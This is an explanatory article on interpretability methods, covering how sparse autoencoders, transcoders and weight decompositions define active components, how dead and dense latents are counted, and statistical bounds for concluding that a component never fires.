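# Components That Never Activate in Sparse Decompositions of Neural Networks: How They Are Detected and What They Mean

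## Sparse decompositions and what it means for a component to be active

A sparse decomposition describes a neural network, or the numbers that pass through it, as a sum of many components, only a few of which are active on any one input. Such decompositions come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs. A few components per input are easier to study than thousands of numbers that all change at once.

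Often a large share of the components is never used. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same recipe to many networks. It left almost no components unused on the language model GPT-2, but 72% unused on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a small language model into 38,912 components and counted only about 10,000 of them as alive. The two papers define "active" differently, and a component can be active under one definition and inactive under another.

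### More components than dimensions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds an activation vector for every token, which in GPT-2 Small consists of 768 numbers. The simplest components would be the individual numbers, called neurons, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the usual explanation, superposition, which means that the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Each concept has a direction in the space of activations, and an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by the concept's strength. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so with more concepts than that, some directions overlap. A readout along one direction then also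 picks up any overlapping concept that is present, which is called interference.

Interference does little harm when each concept is rare. Suppose two concepts share a single dimension, and the first raises its value while the second lowers it. Because the two seldom occur together, a positive value almost always means the first concept is present, and a negative value the second. Shi and colleagues report that a decoder with a cut-off at zero recovers both concepts almost perfectly as they become rarer, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each concept's variance unexplained.

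To recover the concepts from such a mixture, a decomposition needs more components than the activations have dimensions. Researchers don't know in advance how many more it needs, but must choose a number before training. For GPT-2 Small, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) tried sizes from 3,072 to 24,576 in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, which is 4 to 32 times the number of dimensions. The chosen number may be larger than the number of directions the network uses.

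### The sparse autoencoder and the transcoder

The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reproduce an activation vector $x$ from a code in which most entries are zero. It works in three steps, encode, select and decode:

$$p = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \sigma(p), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i d_i .$$

Each of the $n$ components, called a latent (or "feature" in many papers), has an encoder direction and a decoder direction. The encoder direction is one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and produces the pre-activation $p_i$, which measures how far the input points in that direction. The selection rule $\sigma$ keeps some of these scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder direction $d_i$, scaled by $z_i$, is added to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The vector $b$ shifts the input before encoding and shifts the output back. Training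 adjusts all of these to make the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ small. Bussmann and colleagues give the usual definition, that latent $i$ is active on $x$ if $z_i > 0$.

A transcoder has the same parts and a different target. Each layer of a language model contains a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector of each token separately. An autoencoder copies a vector, whereas a transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write it as

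$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and train it to minimise $\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2$ plus a penalty for sparsity. A transcoder can therefore stand in for the MLP, where an autoencoder only describes a vector. The question of when a latent is active takes the same form in both.

### Selection rules

Early sparse autoencoders for language models used ReLU, which keeps every positive score: $z_i = \max(p_i, 0)$. To make the code sparse, the loss adds a penalty $\lambda\|z\|_1$, proportional to the sum of the activations. The penalty also shrinks the activations that ought to be large. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, point to another trouble. When a concept is absent, the score of its latent is low but not always negative, so ReLU lets through small false activations. A lower encoder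 bias removes them, at the price of understating the true ones. Their remedy, JumpReLU, has a learned threshold $\theta_i > 0$ for each latent:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} p_i & \text{if } p_i > \theta_i, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Scores above the threshold pass through unchanged. The loss penalises the number of active latents, regardless of how strongly they activate, but the researcher controls the average number of active latents per input (L0) only indirectly, through the strength of the penalty.

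Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, set the number directly. Their rule, top-k selection, keeps the $k$ highest scores on each token, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. Suppose an autoencoder has six latents, $k = 2$, and the scores on token A are

$$p = (0.9,\; -0.4,\; 2.1,\; 0.3,\; 1.4,\; -1.2).$$

The two highest belong to latents 3 and 5, so $z = (0, 0, 2.1, 0, 1.4, 0)$. Latents 1 and 4 have positive scores and still end at zero. On token B the scores are

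$$p = (-0.6,\; -0.2,\; 0.7,\; -1.1,\; -0.3,\; -0.9).$$

Only latent 3 is positive. On its own, top-k would also keep latent 2 at $-0.2$, which would add latent 2's decoder direction with a negative sign. The code of Gao and colleagues also applies a ReLU, which sets latent 2 to zero and leaves one active latent. They found that the ReLU made no visible difference to training, because the highest scores are almost always positive for reasonable values of $k$. With the ReLU, exactly $k$ latents fire only when at least $k$ scores are positive, although top-k is commonly described as making exactly $k$ latents fire.

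With a fixed $k$, an uninformative token has as many active latents as an informative one. Bussmann and colleagues instead keep the $Bk$ highest scores across a batch of $B$ tokens, so the number of active latents can vary by token. With $k = 2$ and a batch of two tokens, for example, they keep four scores, of which three might come from one token and one from the other. In their tests, the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80.

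The table shows four rules applied to the same scores. The assumed JumpReLU thresholds are 1.0 for latent 1, 0.2 for latent 4 and 0.5 for the others.

| Rule | Latents active on A | Latents active on B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 3 |
| JumpReLU | 3, 4, 5 | 3 |
| Top-k per token, with ReLU | 3, 5 | 3 |
| Top-k over the batch | 1, 3, 5 | 3 |

Latents 2 and 6 are dead on this two-token sample under all four rules. Latent 1 is dead under JumpReLU and per-token top-k but not under the other two, although its encoder and the data do not change.

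The rule for which latents are active can change between training and use. Someone who runs an autoencoder on a single input has no batch to select from, so Bussmann and colleagues switch after training to one fixed threshold, the average over many batches of the smallest activation that survived selection. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, tried a variant with a separate threshold for each latent and saw the average number of active latents per token fall from 360 in training to 289 in use. They attribute the drop to averaging only over batches in which a latent fired, which biases its threshold upwards, most severely for rare latents. Latents that almost never fire are therefore the most likely to lose their few activations in the switch.

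Zhuo and colleagues mainly propose a method for cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent reads the MLP input at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The method pools the latents of all $L$ layers and keeps the $Lk$ with the highest scores for each token, so the number kept per layer can vary within a fixed total. A latent's score is the positive part of its pre-activation multiplied by the norm of its decoder weights, which measures how much the latent would write. Suppose the six latents above belong to two layers, three to each, two latents are kept in total, and the decoder weights of latent 5 have half the norm of the others. On token A, the score of latent 5 falls from 1.4 to 0.7, so latent 1 replaces it with a score of 0.9, and both active latents are now in the first layer. In Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, an even split would give each layer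 10 active latents per token, but layer 16 averaged 14.36 and the last layer 0.90.

### Experts and subcomponents

In a mixture of experts, the counterpart of a dead latent is an expert that never runs. The mixture consists of several small networks or linear maps, called experts, and a router that scores all of them on each input. Only the highest-scoring experts run, and their weighted outputs add up to the layer's output. This selection resembles top-k over latents, but an expert can write in many directions depending on its input, while a latent always writes along one fixed direction. Large language models use such layers to save computation. Interpretability researchers also fit mixtures of linear maps to trained networks. Bushnaq and colleagues class this method with transcoders because both approximate the step from one layer's activations to the next.

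Bushnaq and colleagues decompose the weights themselves. They write each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents,

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top},$$

where each term is a matrix of rank one: it measures its input along the single direction $V_c$ and writes along the single direction $U_c$. The sum may have more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, for the same reason that an autoencoder has more latents than dimensions. No selection rule sets the terms to zero. Every subcomponent belongs to the matrix on every input, and its response $V_c^{\top}x$ is seldom exactly zero. To say which ones are in use, Bushnaq and colleagues rely on causal importance, a learned score between 0 and 1 for how far the network's output depends on the subcomponent. By that measure their model, which has four layers and 67 million parameters, uses 205 subcomponents per token on average.

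### Three meanings of "active"

"Active" can mean that the rule selected the component, that the component contributes a non-negligible amount, or that the output depends on it. Selection is the easiest to check, because one only has to see whether $z_i$ is above zero. A latent's contribution is the size of what it writes, $z_i\|d_i\|$. Bushnaq and colleagues use the matching quantity for a subcomponent, $\|U_c\|\,V_c^{\top}x$. Whether the output depends on a component also involves the rest of the network, so testing this requires removing the component and measuring how the output changes.

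These can differ in a very small network. Suppose the reconstruction has two coordinates, and the next step outputs "yes" if the first coordinate is greater than 1. The rule has selected three latents, P, Q and R, whose contributions sum to $(1.01, 5)$, so the output is "yes".

| Latent | Writes | Selected | Contributes much | Needed for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0, 5) | yes | yes | no |
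| Q | (0.01, 0) | yes | no | yes |
| R | (1, 0) | yes | yes | yes |

P writes more than the other two components combined, but the next step doesn't use the coordinate it writes to. Q writes almost nothing, but removing it makes the first coordinate exactly 1 and flips the output.

Something like P occurs in real models. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) gave Google's Gemma 2 9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and the model answered "Turkish" with probability 0.349. They ranked the latents by a statistical method that looks at how activations vary with the answer. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero barely changed the probability. Setting the 23rd to zero raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter of the size. They chose this prompt after the fact for its contrast, so it shows that such cases exist but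 not how common they are. In their broader tests, across four pairs of model and autoencoder, removing latents picked by a gradient estimate of an intervention's effect also had larger effects on new prompts than removing latents picked by correlation with the answer. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) likewise argues that evidence from activations alone does not establish that a latent has a causal role.

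Whether a component is needed also depends on which others are removed along with it. Two components may push the output in opposite directions, so that removing either one alone changes the output but removing both does not. Bushnaq and colleagues count both such components as important, because they require that removing any combination of unimportant components preserve the output. This is far stricter than testing only the removal of all of them at once.

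If the rule sets a latent to zero on an input, the latent writes nothing there and removing it changes nothing. A latent that the rule never selects on a given sample is therefore not needed on that sample. But a component can be selected constantly and never matter, as P shows, so the two figures at the start measure different things. The 72% for AlphaFold3 is the share of latents that were never selected. Bushnaq and colleagues count a subcomponent as alive if its average causal importance exceeds $10^{-6}$, so the roughly 29,000 others are subcomponents that the output hardly ever depends on. Some of them may respond strongly to the input, only for later layers to suppress the effect.

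### What dead components cost

Simon and colleagues describe dead latents as a limit on capacity. If 70% of a dictionary's 32,000 latents are dead and each live latent stands for one concept, the dictionary can represent at most about 9,600 concepts ($0.3 \times 32{,}000$). It may represent fewer, since several live latents can split a single concept between them. The live latents still have to cover whatever else the activations contain, and if one of them ends up covering several concepts, the superposition that the autoencoder was supposed to undo returns. Gao and colleagues also found that dead latents made reconstruction error substantially worse and wasted computation.

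The capacity argument applies only if the network has more concepts than the decomposition has live components. Otherwise the spare components waste little more than memory and computing time, and Bushnaq and colleagues report theirs simply as unused capacity. A comparison by Zhuo and colleagues suggests that the number of live components is a poor estimate of how many concepts the network has. They trained cross-layer transcoders of equal size on the same model and counted a latent as dead if it had not fired in roughly the last 8.2 million training tokens. With JumpReLU, 41.2% of the latents were dead, compared with 3.2% with cross-layer top-k. The two runs also used different auxiliary losses, so the selection rule may not explain the whole gap, but the number of concepts in the model cannot explain it because it was the same in both runs.

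## Measuring how often each component is selected

Researchers look for unused components by counting how often each one is selected over a large sample of inputs. The count divided by the number of inputs is the component's activation frequency, or "density" in many papers. For a sparse autoencoder the procedure is:

1. Choose a sample of $N$ token positions from text held back from training.
2. Give each of the $n$ latents a counter $c_i$, starting at zero.
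3. Run the text through the network and take the activation vector $x_t$ at each position $t$.
4. Encode the vector, apply the selection rule, and add 1 to the counter of every latent with $z_i(x_t) > 0$.
5. Divide each counter by $N$.

As a formula,

$$f_i = \frac{c_i}{N} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[z_i(x_t) > 0\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A latent that fires on 250 of a million tokens has a frequency of 0.025%. The procedure stores only $n$ integers, so the sample can be as large as computing time allows, and its size limits how much a count of zero can prove. In a mixture of experts, an expert's counter goes up when the router selects it. For weight subcomponents, average causal importance takes the place of the frequency.

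How often a latent fires doesn't show whether it fires on the right tokens. A latent could fire on 1% of tokens and a concept could be present on 1%, with no token in common. For a real network, nobody has a list of the tokens on which a concept is present. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) is a benchmark of artificial data that includes such a list, so researchers can also measure each latent's precision and recall as a detector of the concept it matches best.

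### Choosing the inputs

A latent's frequency can vary widely between samples. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a latent that responds to Arabic script in a one-layer language model. Arabic text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Removing all Arabic from the sample would cut the latent's frequency by about four fifths, while the latent would probably fire on a large share of tokens in Arabic newspapers. If people use a model for conversation, a count on web pages could miss latents that fire only in chats.

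A latent's measured frequency also depends on which token positions are counted. Texts in a batch differ in length, and software usually fills up the shorter ones with padding tokens. These aren't part of the text, so there is no reason to count them. If padding takes up a fifth of the positions and is counted anyway, a latent that fires on 1% of real tokens and never on padding gets a frequency of 0.8%, while a latent that fires on all the padding gets at least 20%.

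The first token of a text is harder to handle. Gao and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small, its activation vector is more than ten times as long as those at other positions, except in layers near the start and end of the network. A latent that fired only on first tokens would have a frequency of 1.6% with the 64-token texts they used, and 0.1% with 1,024-token texts. It would count as dead if the researcher left out first positions.

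Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, kept only the positions at which their model generates speech and dropped those at which it reads the prompt, because their method intervenes only during generation. To find latents connected with an emotion, they also counted sentences instead of tokens. A latent counts as active in a sentence $u$ if it fires at least once in it, which gives the rate

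$$r_i = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{u \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[z_i(x_{u,t}) > 0 \text{ for some } t\big]$$

over a set $D$ of sentences. They compared each latent's rate in emotional and neutral readings of the same sentences, and then raised the activations of the latents with the largest difference. The resulting speech scored 0.912 for alignment with anger, against 0.825 when they chose latents by token counts and 0.822 by size of activation. For sadness the advantage was small (0.880 against 0.864 and 0.866). They chose sentence counts because an emotion usually lasts for a whole utterance, while a single token covers only a short piece of sound.

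Sentence or document rates can be far above token rates. If a latent fires independently on each token with frequency $f$, it fires at least once in a text of $T$ tokens with probability $1 - (1-f)^T$. For $f = 0.78\%$ and $T = 100$, this is 54%. If the latent instead fires on every token of 0.78% of texts and nowhere else, its document rate is also 0.78%. The two ways of counting can therefore rank live latents differently, but they identify the same dead latents, since a latent that fires on no token fires in no document. The two rates are the same when each text yields a single vector, as in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), where each input represents the abstract of a scientific paper.

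For autoencoders whose selection rule changes after training, the count also depends on which rule the researcher applies. Gao and colleagues point out that top-k without an encoder bias is equivalent to a threshold that varies with each input so that exactly $k$ latents pass. A fixed threshold may therefore select a latent that top-k excluded because others scored higher on that token, or exclude one that top-k selected because the others scored lower. A frequency meant to describe the finished autoencoder should be measured with the rule it will use in practice.

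### The budget rule

The frequencies of all latents together have a fixed sum. Adding up the formula over latents and exchanging the order of the two sums gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[z_i(x_t) > 0\big] = L_0 .$$

The inner sum is the number of latents active on token $t$, and its average over tokens is L0 by definition, whatever the selection rule. Under per-token top-k, the inner sum equals $k$ on every token if all the selected scores are positive, so the frequencies sum to $k$.

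With $k = 64$ and 8,192 latents, the mean frequency is $64/8{,}192 = 0.78\%$, whatever the latents have learned. If 70% of them are dead, all 64 activations come from the remaining 2,458 or so, which therefore average $64/2{,}458 = 2.6\%$. In general, if a fraction $D$ of the latents is dead, the live ones fire on average $1/(1-D)$ times as often as they would if none were dead.

The mean over all latents therefore doesn't show whether any are dead. The autoencoder of Du and colleagues has 4,096 latents and $k = 32$, the same ratio as in the example. Their measured mean matched the expected 0.78%, and they took this as confirmation that the selection rule was working. The mean would have been the same with 70% of the latents dead. The evidence that none were dead comes from a separate check, in which they found no latent that had been inactive for a million tokens.

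The L0 budget also does not determine how frequencies are spread around the mean. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that when autoencoders are trained with a penalty on L0, the penalty is the same whether all latents fire at a moderate rate or a few fire constantly and the rest hardly ever. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compared three kinds of autoencoder with an L0 of 32. The median latent fired on 0.43% of tokens with ordinary top-k, on 0.24% in a variant that uses gradients, and on 1.10% in autoencoders trained end to end, that is, to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. The gradient variant had the fewest latents that fired on more than 1% of tokens, but the most that fired on more than 10%.

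Some settings make high firing frequencies unavoidable. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2,048 latents and $k = 512$, so its latents fire on 25% of tokens on average.

### The histogram of log frequencies

Frequencies range from one in millions to almost 1, so researchers plot a histogram of $\log_{10} f_i$. The table is a rough guide to reading a histogram made from 10 million tokens. The boundaries between the histogram's parts depend on $k$, $n$ and the sample.

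| Part | Frequency | Activations counted | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 | 0 | dead on this sample |
| Low-frequency cluster | about $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 10 to 100 | rare concepts, or latents close to dying |
| Main body | about $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-2}$ | 1,000 to 100,000 | ordinary sparse latents |
| Dense end | above $10^{-1}$ | over 1 million | latents active on more than a tenth of tokens |

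Not every histogram has all four parts. Gao and colleagues counted activations across 15 million tokens and found a single peak close to a normal curve, without the separate low-frequency cluster that others had reported. With $k$ held fixed, the peak moved left as they added latents, as the budget rule predicts. When frequencies follow a normal curve on a log axis, their median is well below their mean. For example, if one standard deviation is a factor of five and the mean is 0.78%, the median is about 0.21%, so most latents fire far less often than the mean rate of $k/n$.

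Zeros need a separate bar because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which can't be plotted on the axis. Some plotting programs leave such values out. If 70% of 8,192 latents are dead, the histogram then shows only the 2,458 live ones, and a reader would notice the omission only by adding up the heights of the bars. Another common fix is to add a tiny constant before taking logarithms. A constant of $10^{-10}$ puts all dead latents in a spike at $-10$, but the distance between the spike and the other latents then depends on the constant, not the data. In a sample of 10 million tokens, the smallest frequency above zero is $10^{-7}$, so anything plotted to the left of $-7$ represents a latent with zero frequency. A bar labelled "0", set apart from the axis and marked with its count, avoids both problems.

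Averages of log frequency have the same defect. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* gives a mean log density for each autoencoder. A single dead latent would make this mean minus infinity unless the calculation excluded that latent or added a constant before taking the log. In that work, dead latents appeared only at $k = 16$, and none remained by the end of training.

### Weighting by the size of activations

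Counting how often a latent is active gives an activation of 0.01 the same weight as one of 20. Gao and colleagues found that the third most frequent latent in their GPT-2 Small autoencoders always detected the first position in a text. That position is 1.6% of the tokens in a 64-token text, but the latent was active on about 30%. Its activation was usually between 14.6 and 14.8 at the first token. Elsewhere it was much smaller and followed no pattern they could interpret, which they attributed to interference. Most of this latent's count therefore comes from activations that probably mean nothing.

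The Arabic-script latent is a milder case. Only 25% of the tokens that barely activated it were Arabic, compared with 98% of the tokens that activated it above 5. Bricken and colleagues therefore also plotted its activations weighted by their size, and Arabic text accounted for most of the weighted total.

To compare latents with each other, Gao and colleagues use the average squared activation, which they call importance:

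$$I_i = \mathbb{E}[z_i^2] = f_i \cdot \mathbb{E}[z_i^2 \mid z_i > 0].$$

The square comes from the reconstruction error. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the error vector, and let the decoder direction $d_i$ have length one. Removing latent $i$ changes the error to $e + z_i d_i$, whose squared length is

$$\|e\|^2 + 2 z_i\, e \cdot d_i + z_i^2 .$$

The middle term averages to zero when the decoder is the best least-squares fit for the given codes. The mean squared error then rises by exactly $\mathbb{E}[z_i^2]$. A trained autoencoder's decoder is only close to the best fit, so importance only approximates this increase.

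Counts and weighted measures rank latents differently when the rarer latent is much stronger. Suppose latent A fires often and weakly, and latent B seldom and strongly:

| Latent | Frequency | Activation when active | Average activation | Average squared activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.1% | 5 | 0.005 | 0.025 |

Latent A fires 100 times as often as latent B and has twice the average activation, but B's importance is 25 times A's. B is more important than A whenever the ratio of B's mean squared activation to A's, each taken over the tokens on which that latent fires, is greater than the ratio of A's frequency to B's. A dead latent scores zero on all these measures, so counting activations is enough to find it. The measures can disagree about rarely active latents, so a researcher who deletes every latent below some low frequency may delete one like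 B.

### Dense latents

The most frequently active latents, at the right-hand end of the histogram, look like a failure of the method, since an autoencoder is supposed to give sparse codes. They are also often hard to interpret. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), one latent was active on 99.3% of token positions, and its automatically written explanation predicted its activity poorly, with an F1 score of 0.40 out of 1. A latent for a raised hemidiaphragm, active on 0.03% of positions, scored 0.97. But across all latents there, frequency and interpretability were not correlated. Smith and colleagues did find a correlation in Google's Gemma 2 9B, where more frequently active latents had lower scores.

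Smith and colleagues also tried to get rid of dense latents. They trained JumpReLU autoencoders with a penalty proportional to

$$\sum_i f_i\left(1 + \frac{f_i}{f_0}\right),$$

in which $f_0$ is a chosen frequency. A latent far below $f_0$ pays roughly in proportion to its frequency, as with the ordinary L0 penalty, and a latent far above it pays in proportion to the square. Dense latents almost vanished, at the price of slightly worse reconstruction. Smith and colleagues weren't sure that this was an improvement. The dense latents may have stood for something real, or the penalty may have broken each one into several less frequent latents that are just as hard to interpret.

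Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents come from the autoencoder's training or from the language model. They define a latent as dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. They trained a top-k autoencoder on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens of web text, and measured frequencies on 100 million tokens from another web collection. They then removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. If training produced dense latents, the new autoencoder should have had them too, but it had virtually none, with either 16,384 or 32,768 latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of latents that weren't dense, dense latents appeared again. The number of dense latents settled within about 100,000 training steps,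 and longer training didn't reduce it.

This is good evidence that dense latents depend on something in the model's activations, but weaker evidence that each dense latent means something. The control matched the number of latents removed, but dense latents probably carry more of the variation in the activations, so the experiment doesn't distinguish a signal that is always present from one that is large.

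Dense latents also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent can only add a positive multiple of its decoder direction, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If the quantity is rarely near zero, one of the two fires on most tokens. To measure the pairing, Sun and colleagues multiply the cosine similarity of two latents' encoder directions by that of their decoder directions, and take the highest product over all possible partners. For exact opposites the product is $(-1)(-1) = 1$. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, particularly those active on more than 30% of tokens. (Two identical latents would also score 1, but Sun and colleagues checked and found no such pairs.)

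Gao and colleagues had noticed opposing pairs in GPT-2 Small and suspected a failure of optimisation, in which the less frequent latent cancels false activations of the other. Sun and colleagues' two-sided reading better fits at least one pair in Gemma. The pair's combined activation closely follows the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. When Sun and colleagues removed the pair's direction, the entropy fell. The effect was smaller when they froze the model's normalisation step, so the direction appears to act through that step.

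Sun and colleagues then sorted dense latents into classes with automatic tests, mostly on Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's published collection of JumpReLU autoencoders.

| Class | Test |
|---|---|
| Position | rank correlation above 0.4 with the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text |
| Context-binding | over 75% of the changes caused by steering go towards the intended topic |
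| Nullspace | over 20% of the encoder direction lies where it has least direct effect on the next token |
| Alphabet | at least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes or suppresses begin with the same character |
| Meaningful-word | the token's being a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts firing well |
| Principal component | cosine similarity above 0.75 with the direction of greatest variance |

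Independent evidence supports the position class. The two most frequent latents that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small also track position, one growing stronger through the text and the other weaker. The context-binding class is more speculative, and its latents seem to represent whatever topic the current text is about. When Sun and colleagues steered the model with such a latent, a second language model compared the continuation with passages that had activated the latent. It found the comparison unclear in 2 to 5% of cases when the passages came from the same text, and in 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a general property too abstract to describe could produce the same pattern.

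Sun and colleagues base their case for calling dense latents features on these tests and the retraining experiment. Some information, such as the current position in a sentence, is relevant to the prediction at every token, so it would be useful for a network to represent it in a fixed direction all the time. An autoencoder that accurately reproduces the activations of such a network must have latents that are active much of the time. However, Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they think some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

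Dense latents use part of the sparsity budget, whether or not they have been explained. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, 21 dense alphabet latents made up 20% of all dense latents, which implies about 105 dense latents in a dictionary of about 16,000. Each dense latent is active on more than a tenth of tokens, so together these 105 account for more than ten of the latents active on an average token, although they are less than 1% of the dictionary.

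## Deciding that a component is never selected

A count of zero shows that a component was inactive on the sample. It doesn't show that the component would stay inactive on more data. Suppose a latent fires on a fraction $p$ of all tokens. It misses one randomly chosen token with probability $1-p$, and it misses all of $N$ independently chosen tokens with probability

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN},$$

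where the approximation is accurate for small $p$. A latent that fires on one token in a million has a 37% chance of staying silent through a sample of a million tokens.

### The upper bound of 3/N

The same formula limits how frequent a silent latent can plausibly be. Setting the chance of silence to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

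When a latent never fires in a sample of $N$ tokens, statisticians take $3/N$ as the 95% upper bound on its frequency, because a latent with a higher frequency would fire at least once in more than 95% of such samples. No activations in 1 million tokens gives a bound of 3 in a million. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100 million would require 300 million tokens.

A latent can satisfy the bound and still be alive. Suppose 1,000 latents each fire on 1 token in 10 million, and we count their activations over 10 million tokens. Each latent fires once on average and stays silent with probability $e^{-1} = 0.368$, so about 368 of them look dead, although none is. The bound still holds, because their true frequency is below 3 in 10 million. Such latents could still be useful, since each would fire about 4,000 times in the 40 billion tokens on which Gao and colleagues trained their largest autoencoder.

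The bound is also valid only for a single latent chosen in advance, but researchers search a whole dictionary for zeros. If 16,384 latents all had a frequency of exactly $3/N$, about 819 of them would stay silent. To cover all 16,384 at once with 95% confidence, the bound can allow each latent only a $0.05/16{,}384$ chance of silence, which raises the bound from $3/N$ to about $12.7/N$.

### Tokens from the same document

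The derivation assumes that tokens are independent draws, but tokens from the same document resemble each other. The thousandth token of an English article adds very little evidence about whether a latent for Arabic script is dead, because the first few tokens already made Arabic text unlikely. For a latent whose activation depends on a text's topic or language, the number of independent draws is closer to the number of documents than to the number of tokens.

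Suppose the sample has $D$ documents of $T$ tokens each, so that $N = DT$. A latent fires in a fraction $q$ of documents, and in those documents it fires on $m$ tokens on average. Its frequency per token is then $f = qm/T$. Silence in all $D$ documents limits $q$ to $3/D$, and therefore

$$f \le \frac{3}{D}\cdot\frac{m}{T} = \frac{3m}{N}.$$

The bound is weaker by a factor of $m$. With a million tokens in 1,000 documents, the bound is 3 in a million for a latent that fires once per relevant document, 3 in 100,000 for one that fires ten times, and 3 in 1,000 for one that fires on every token of such a document. Nobody can measure $m$ for a latent that has never fired, but the live latents in the same dictionary give a rough idea of it if the dead ones resemble them.

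Short excerpts from many documents are therefore more informative than the same number of tokens from a few long ones. Gao and colleagues used 64 tokens per text, so 10 million tokens make up 156,250 texts. Since $m$ cannot exceed 64, the bound is at worst 64 times weaker if the texts come from different documents. But such a sample contains no later token positions.

Dependence can be much stronger outside language. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained autoencoders on GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model that holds a vector for each of 40,962 points on the globe. They defined a latent as dead if it had not been among the top $k$ for the past 5 million vectors, which come from only about 122 snapshots of the weather. The snapshots are six hours apart, so 122 in chronological order would cover one month. Some of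 the latents follow the seasons, and a latent for a winter phenomenon could easily be inactive for a month in summer and be wrongly counted as dead. Drawing snapshots at random from the 40 years of data would avoid this error.

### Estimating what the sample missed

Ecologists have a similar problem when a survey of a forest misses some of its species. The Good–Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953, judges the unseen species by those seen exactly once. Let $N_r$ be the number of latents that fired on exactly $r$ tokens, so that $N_0$ is the number of silent latents. As *Two Questions about Data-Oriented Parsing* sets out, the estimator replaces an observed count $r$ with

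$$r^* = (r+1)\frac{N_{r+1}}{N_r}.$$

For a silent latent this gives $N_1/N_0$, and dividing by the number of tokens gives an estimated average frequency of $N_1/(N_0N)$.

The estimate works because the expected value of $N_1/N$ nearly equals the expected total frequency of the silent latents. A latent with frequency $p_i$ fires exactly once with probability $Np_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$, so the expected value of $N_1/N$ is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$. The expected total frequency of the silent latents is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^N$. In the example of 1,000 rare latents, about 368 are silent and about 368 fire exactly once. The estimated average frequency of the silent latents is therefore $368/(368 \times 10^7)$, or 1 in 10 million, which is the true frequency.

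The original Good-Turing estimator assumes that each observation belongs to one species, but a token activates several latents. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) covers observations that can belong to several species. It gives an estimator of the same form as the original and proves guarantees for its accuracy. There seems to be no published application to latents, experts or weight subcomponents, although researchers could read $N_1$ from the counters they already keep.

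$N_1$, the number of latents that fire exactly once, would also indicate how much a longer count could change. On average, a second sample of the same size activates at most $N_1$ of the silent latents. If 5,734 of 8,192 latents are silent on a million tokens and 40 fire exactly once, a second million tokens of the same kind should activate at most about 40 of the 5,734. A researcher could then be fairly confident that nearly all the others would stay silent on those tokens.

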